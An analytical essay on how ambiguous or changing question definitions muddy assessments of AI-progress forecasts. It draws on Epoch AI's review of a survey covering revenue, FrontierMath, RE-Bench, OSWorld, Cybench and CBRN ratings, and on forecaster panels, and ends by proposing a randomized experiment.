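These records rarely show whether people misjudged AI or misread the question. Epoch AI tried to separate the two errors for revenue, where the median forecast was about half the actual figure. The survey asked for annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year), but some respondents might have forecast the total for 2025 instead. Of the 33 who explained their forecasts, nine clearly meant annualised revenue and two the full-year total. The other 22 explanations were too vague to tell.

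An outdated starting figure also explains part of the error. The survey gave current revenue as $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's figure from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the end-of-year total for OpenAI and Anthropic at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the survey's starting figure, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $21.8 billion. By this rough calculation, the old figure accounts for about 40% of the shortfall, and faster growth than expected accounts for the other 60%. Epoch AI also concludes that growth was the main reason.

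Some respondents seem to have misread the RE-Bench question. They forecast scores above 1.82, the average of the estimated maximum scores on the benchmark's seven tasks. Epoch AI suspects that they hadn't considered this limit. The official result uses only five of the seven tasks, so it doesn't quite match what the question seems to ask for either.

On FrontierMath, the median forecast of 40% was very close to the final score of 40.7%, but the starting and final scores came from different testers. The survey's starting score of roughly 24% was OpenAI's own figure for o3. Epoch AI, which measured the final score, recorded at most 18.7% for that model. By Epoch AI's measurements alone, the best score rose by 22 points, compared with the 16 points that the median forecaster expected from the survey's figures. Forecasters may have got the level right partly because the higher starting score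 offset their underestimate of the gain.

The writer of Epoch AI's article had expected FrontierMath scores to clearly exceed 50% in 2025, and thought even 75% was reasonable. He blames himself for misjudging which problems models could solve and for reading too much into o3's sudden improvement. But the faulty problems that Epoch AI corrected in June 2026 probably kept scores on the old version from going much above 57%, so a forecast of 75% may have overestimated the accuracy of the answer key as well as the ability of the models.

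OSWorld is even harder to interpret. Its developers changed most of the tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks use live web pages. Epoch AI first gave the result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%. The median forecast of 60% was too low in either case, but the forecasters were predicting scores on a test that changed halfway through the year.

Forecasters also misjudged whether companies would report results. Many expected AI companies to avoid publishing high Cybench scores because these might attract scrutiny of their models' hacking abilities. The best published score was 20 points above the median forecast. Respondents who judged the models' abilities correctly could still have forecast too low a score because they expected too much secrecy.

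A model could meet OpenAI's "high" rating for CBRN risks either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by substantially helping somebody with only basic training. Many respondents argued that new threats would be difficult, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But they also didn't expect models to help beginners much, and meeting that second condition was enough to raise the rating. This was mainly a mistake about what AI could do, although concentrating on the first condition would have made it more likely.

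People who analyse forecasts can misread definitions too. The Forecasting Research Institute revised the first report on its expert panel after a blogger, titotal, pointed out an error. A comment under the institute's *Introducing LEAP* traces the error to a question that asked for a "metaprediction", a forecast of what other people will judge. Such answers are easy to mistake for probabilities. If experts expect 30% of a future panel to say that AI has progressed rapidly, they might still see only a 5% chance that a majority will say so.

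Even a forecast that everyone reads correctly may not reflect what forecasters think is important. In early 2026 the median superforecaster on the same panel expected AI to beat ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy, by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that many of them thought the test favoured AI. The test compares new AI forecasts with a 2024 human score, has many questions on data such as weather and share prices, and lets AI systems try again every two weeks. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in this reading, but the explanations it quotes suggest that the early date was partly a forecast about the test's design.

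No study seems to have isolated how much definitions affect the accuracy of AI forecasts. Sarma and colleagues report that asking about the same AI milestone in different ways can shift people's estimates by 10 to 15 years, but this doesn't show whether the forecasts become more or less accurate. They also say that too few forecasts have resolved to judge calibration on the larger questions about AGI.

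An experiment could do better by randomly splitting forecasters into three groups on the same day. One group would forecast the strict version of a question, another the loose version, and the third the headline alone. If the answers averaged 15%, 70% and 60%, most people in the third group would probably have had the loose version in mind. Once both versions had resolved, the first two groups' scores would measure how well people had judged AI, because it would be clear which question each group had answered.
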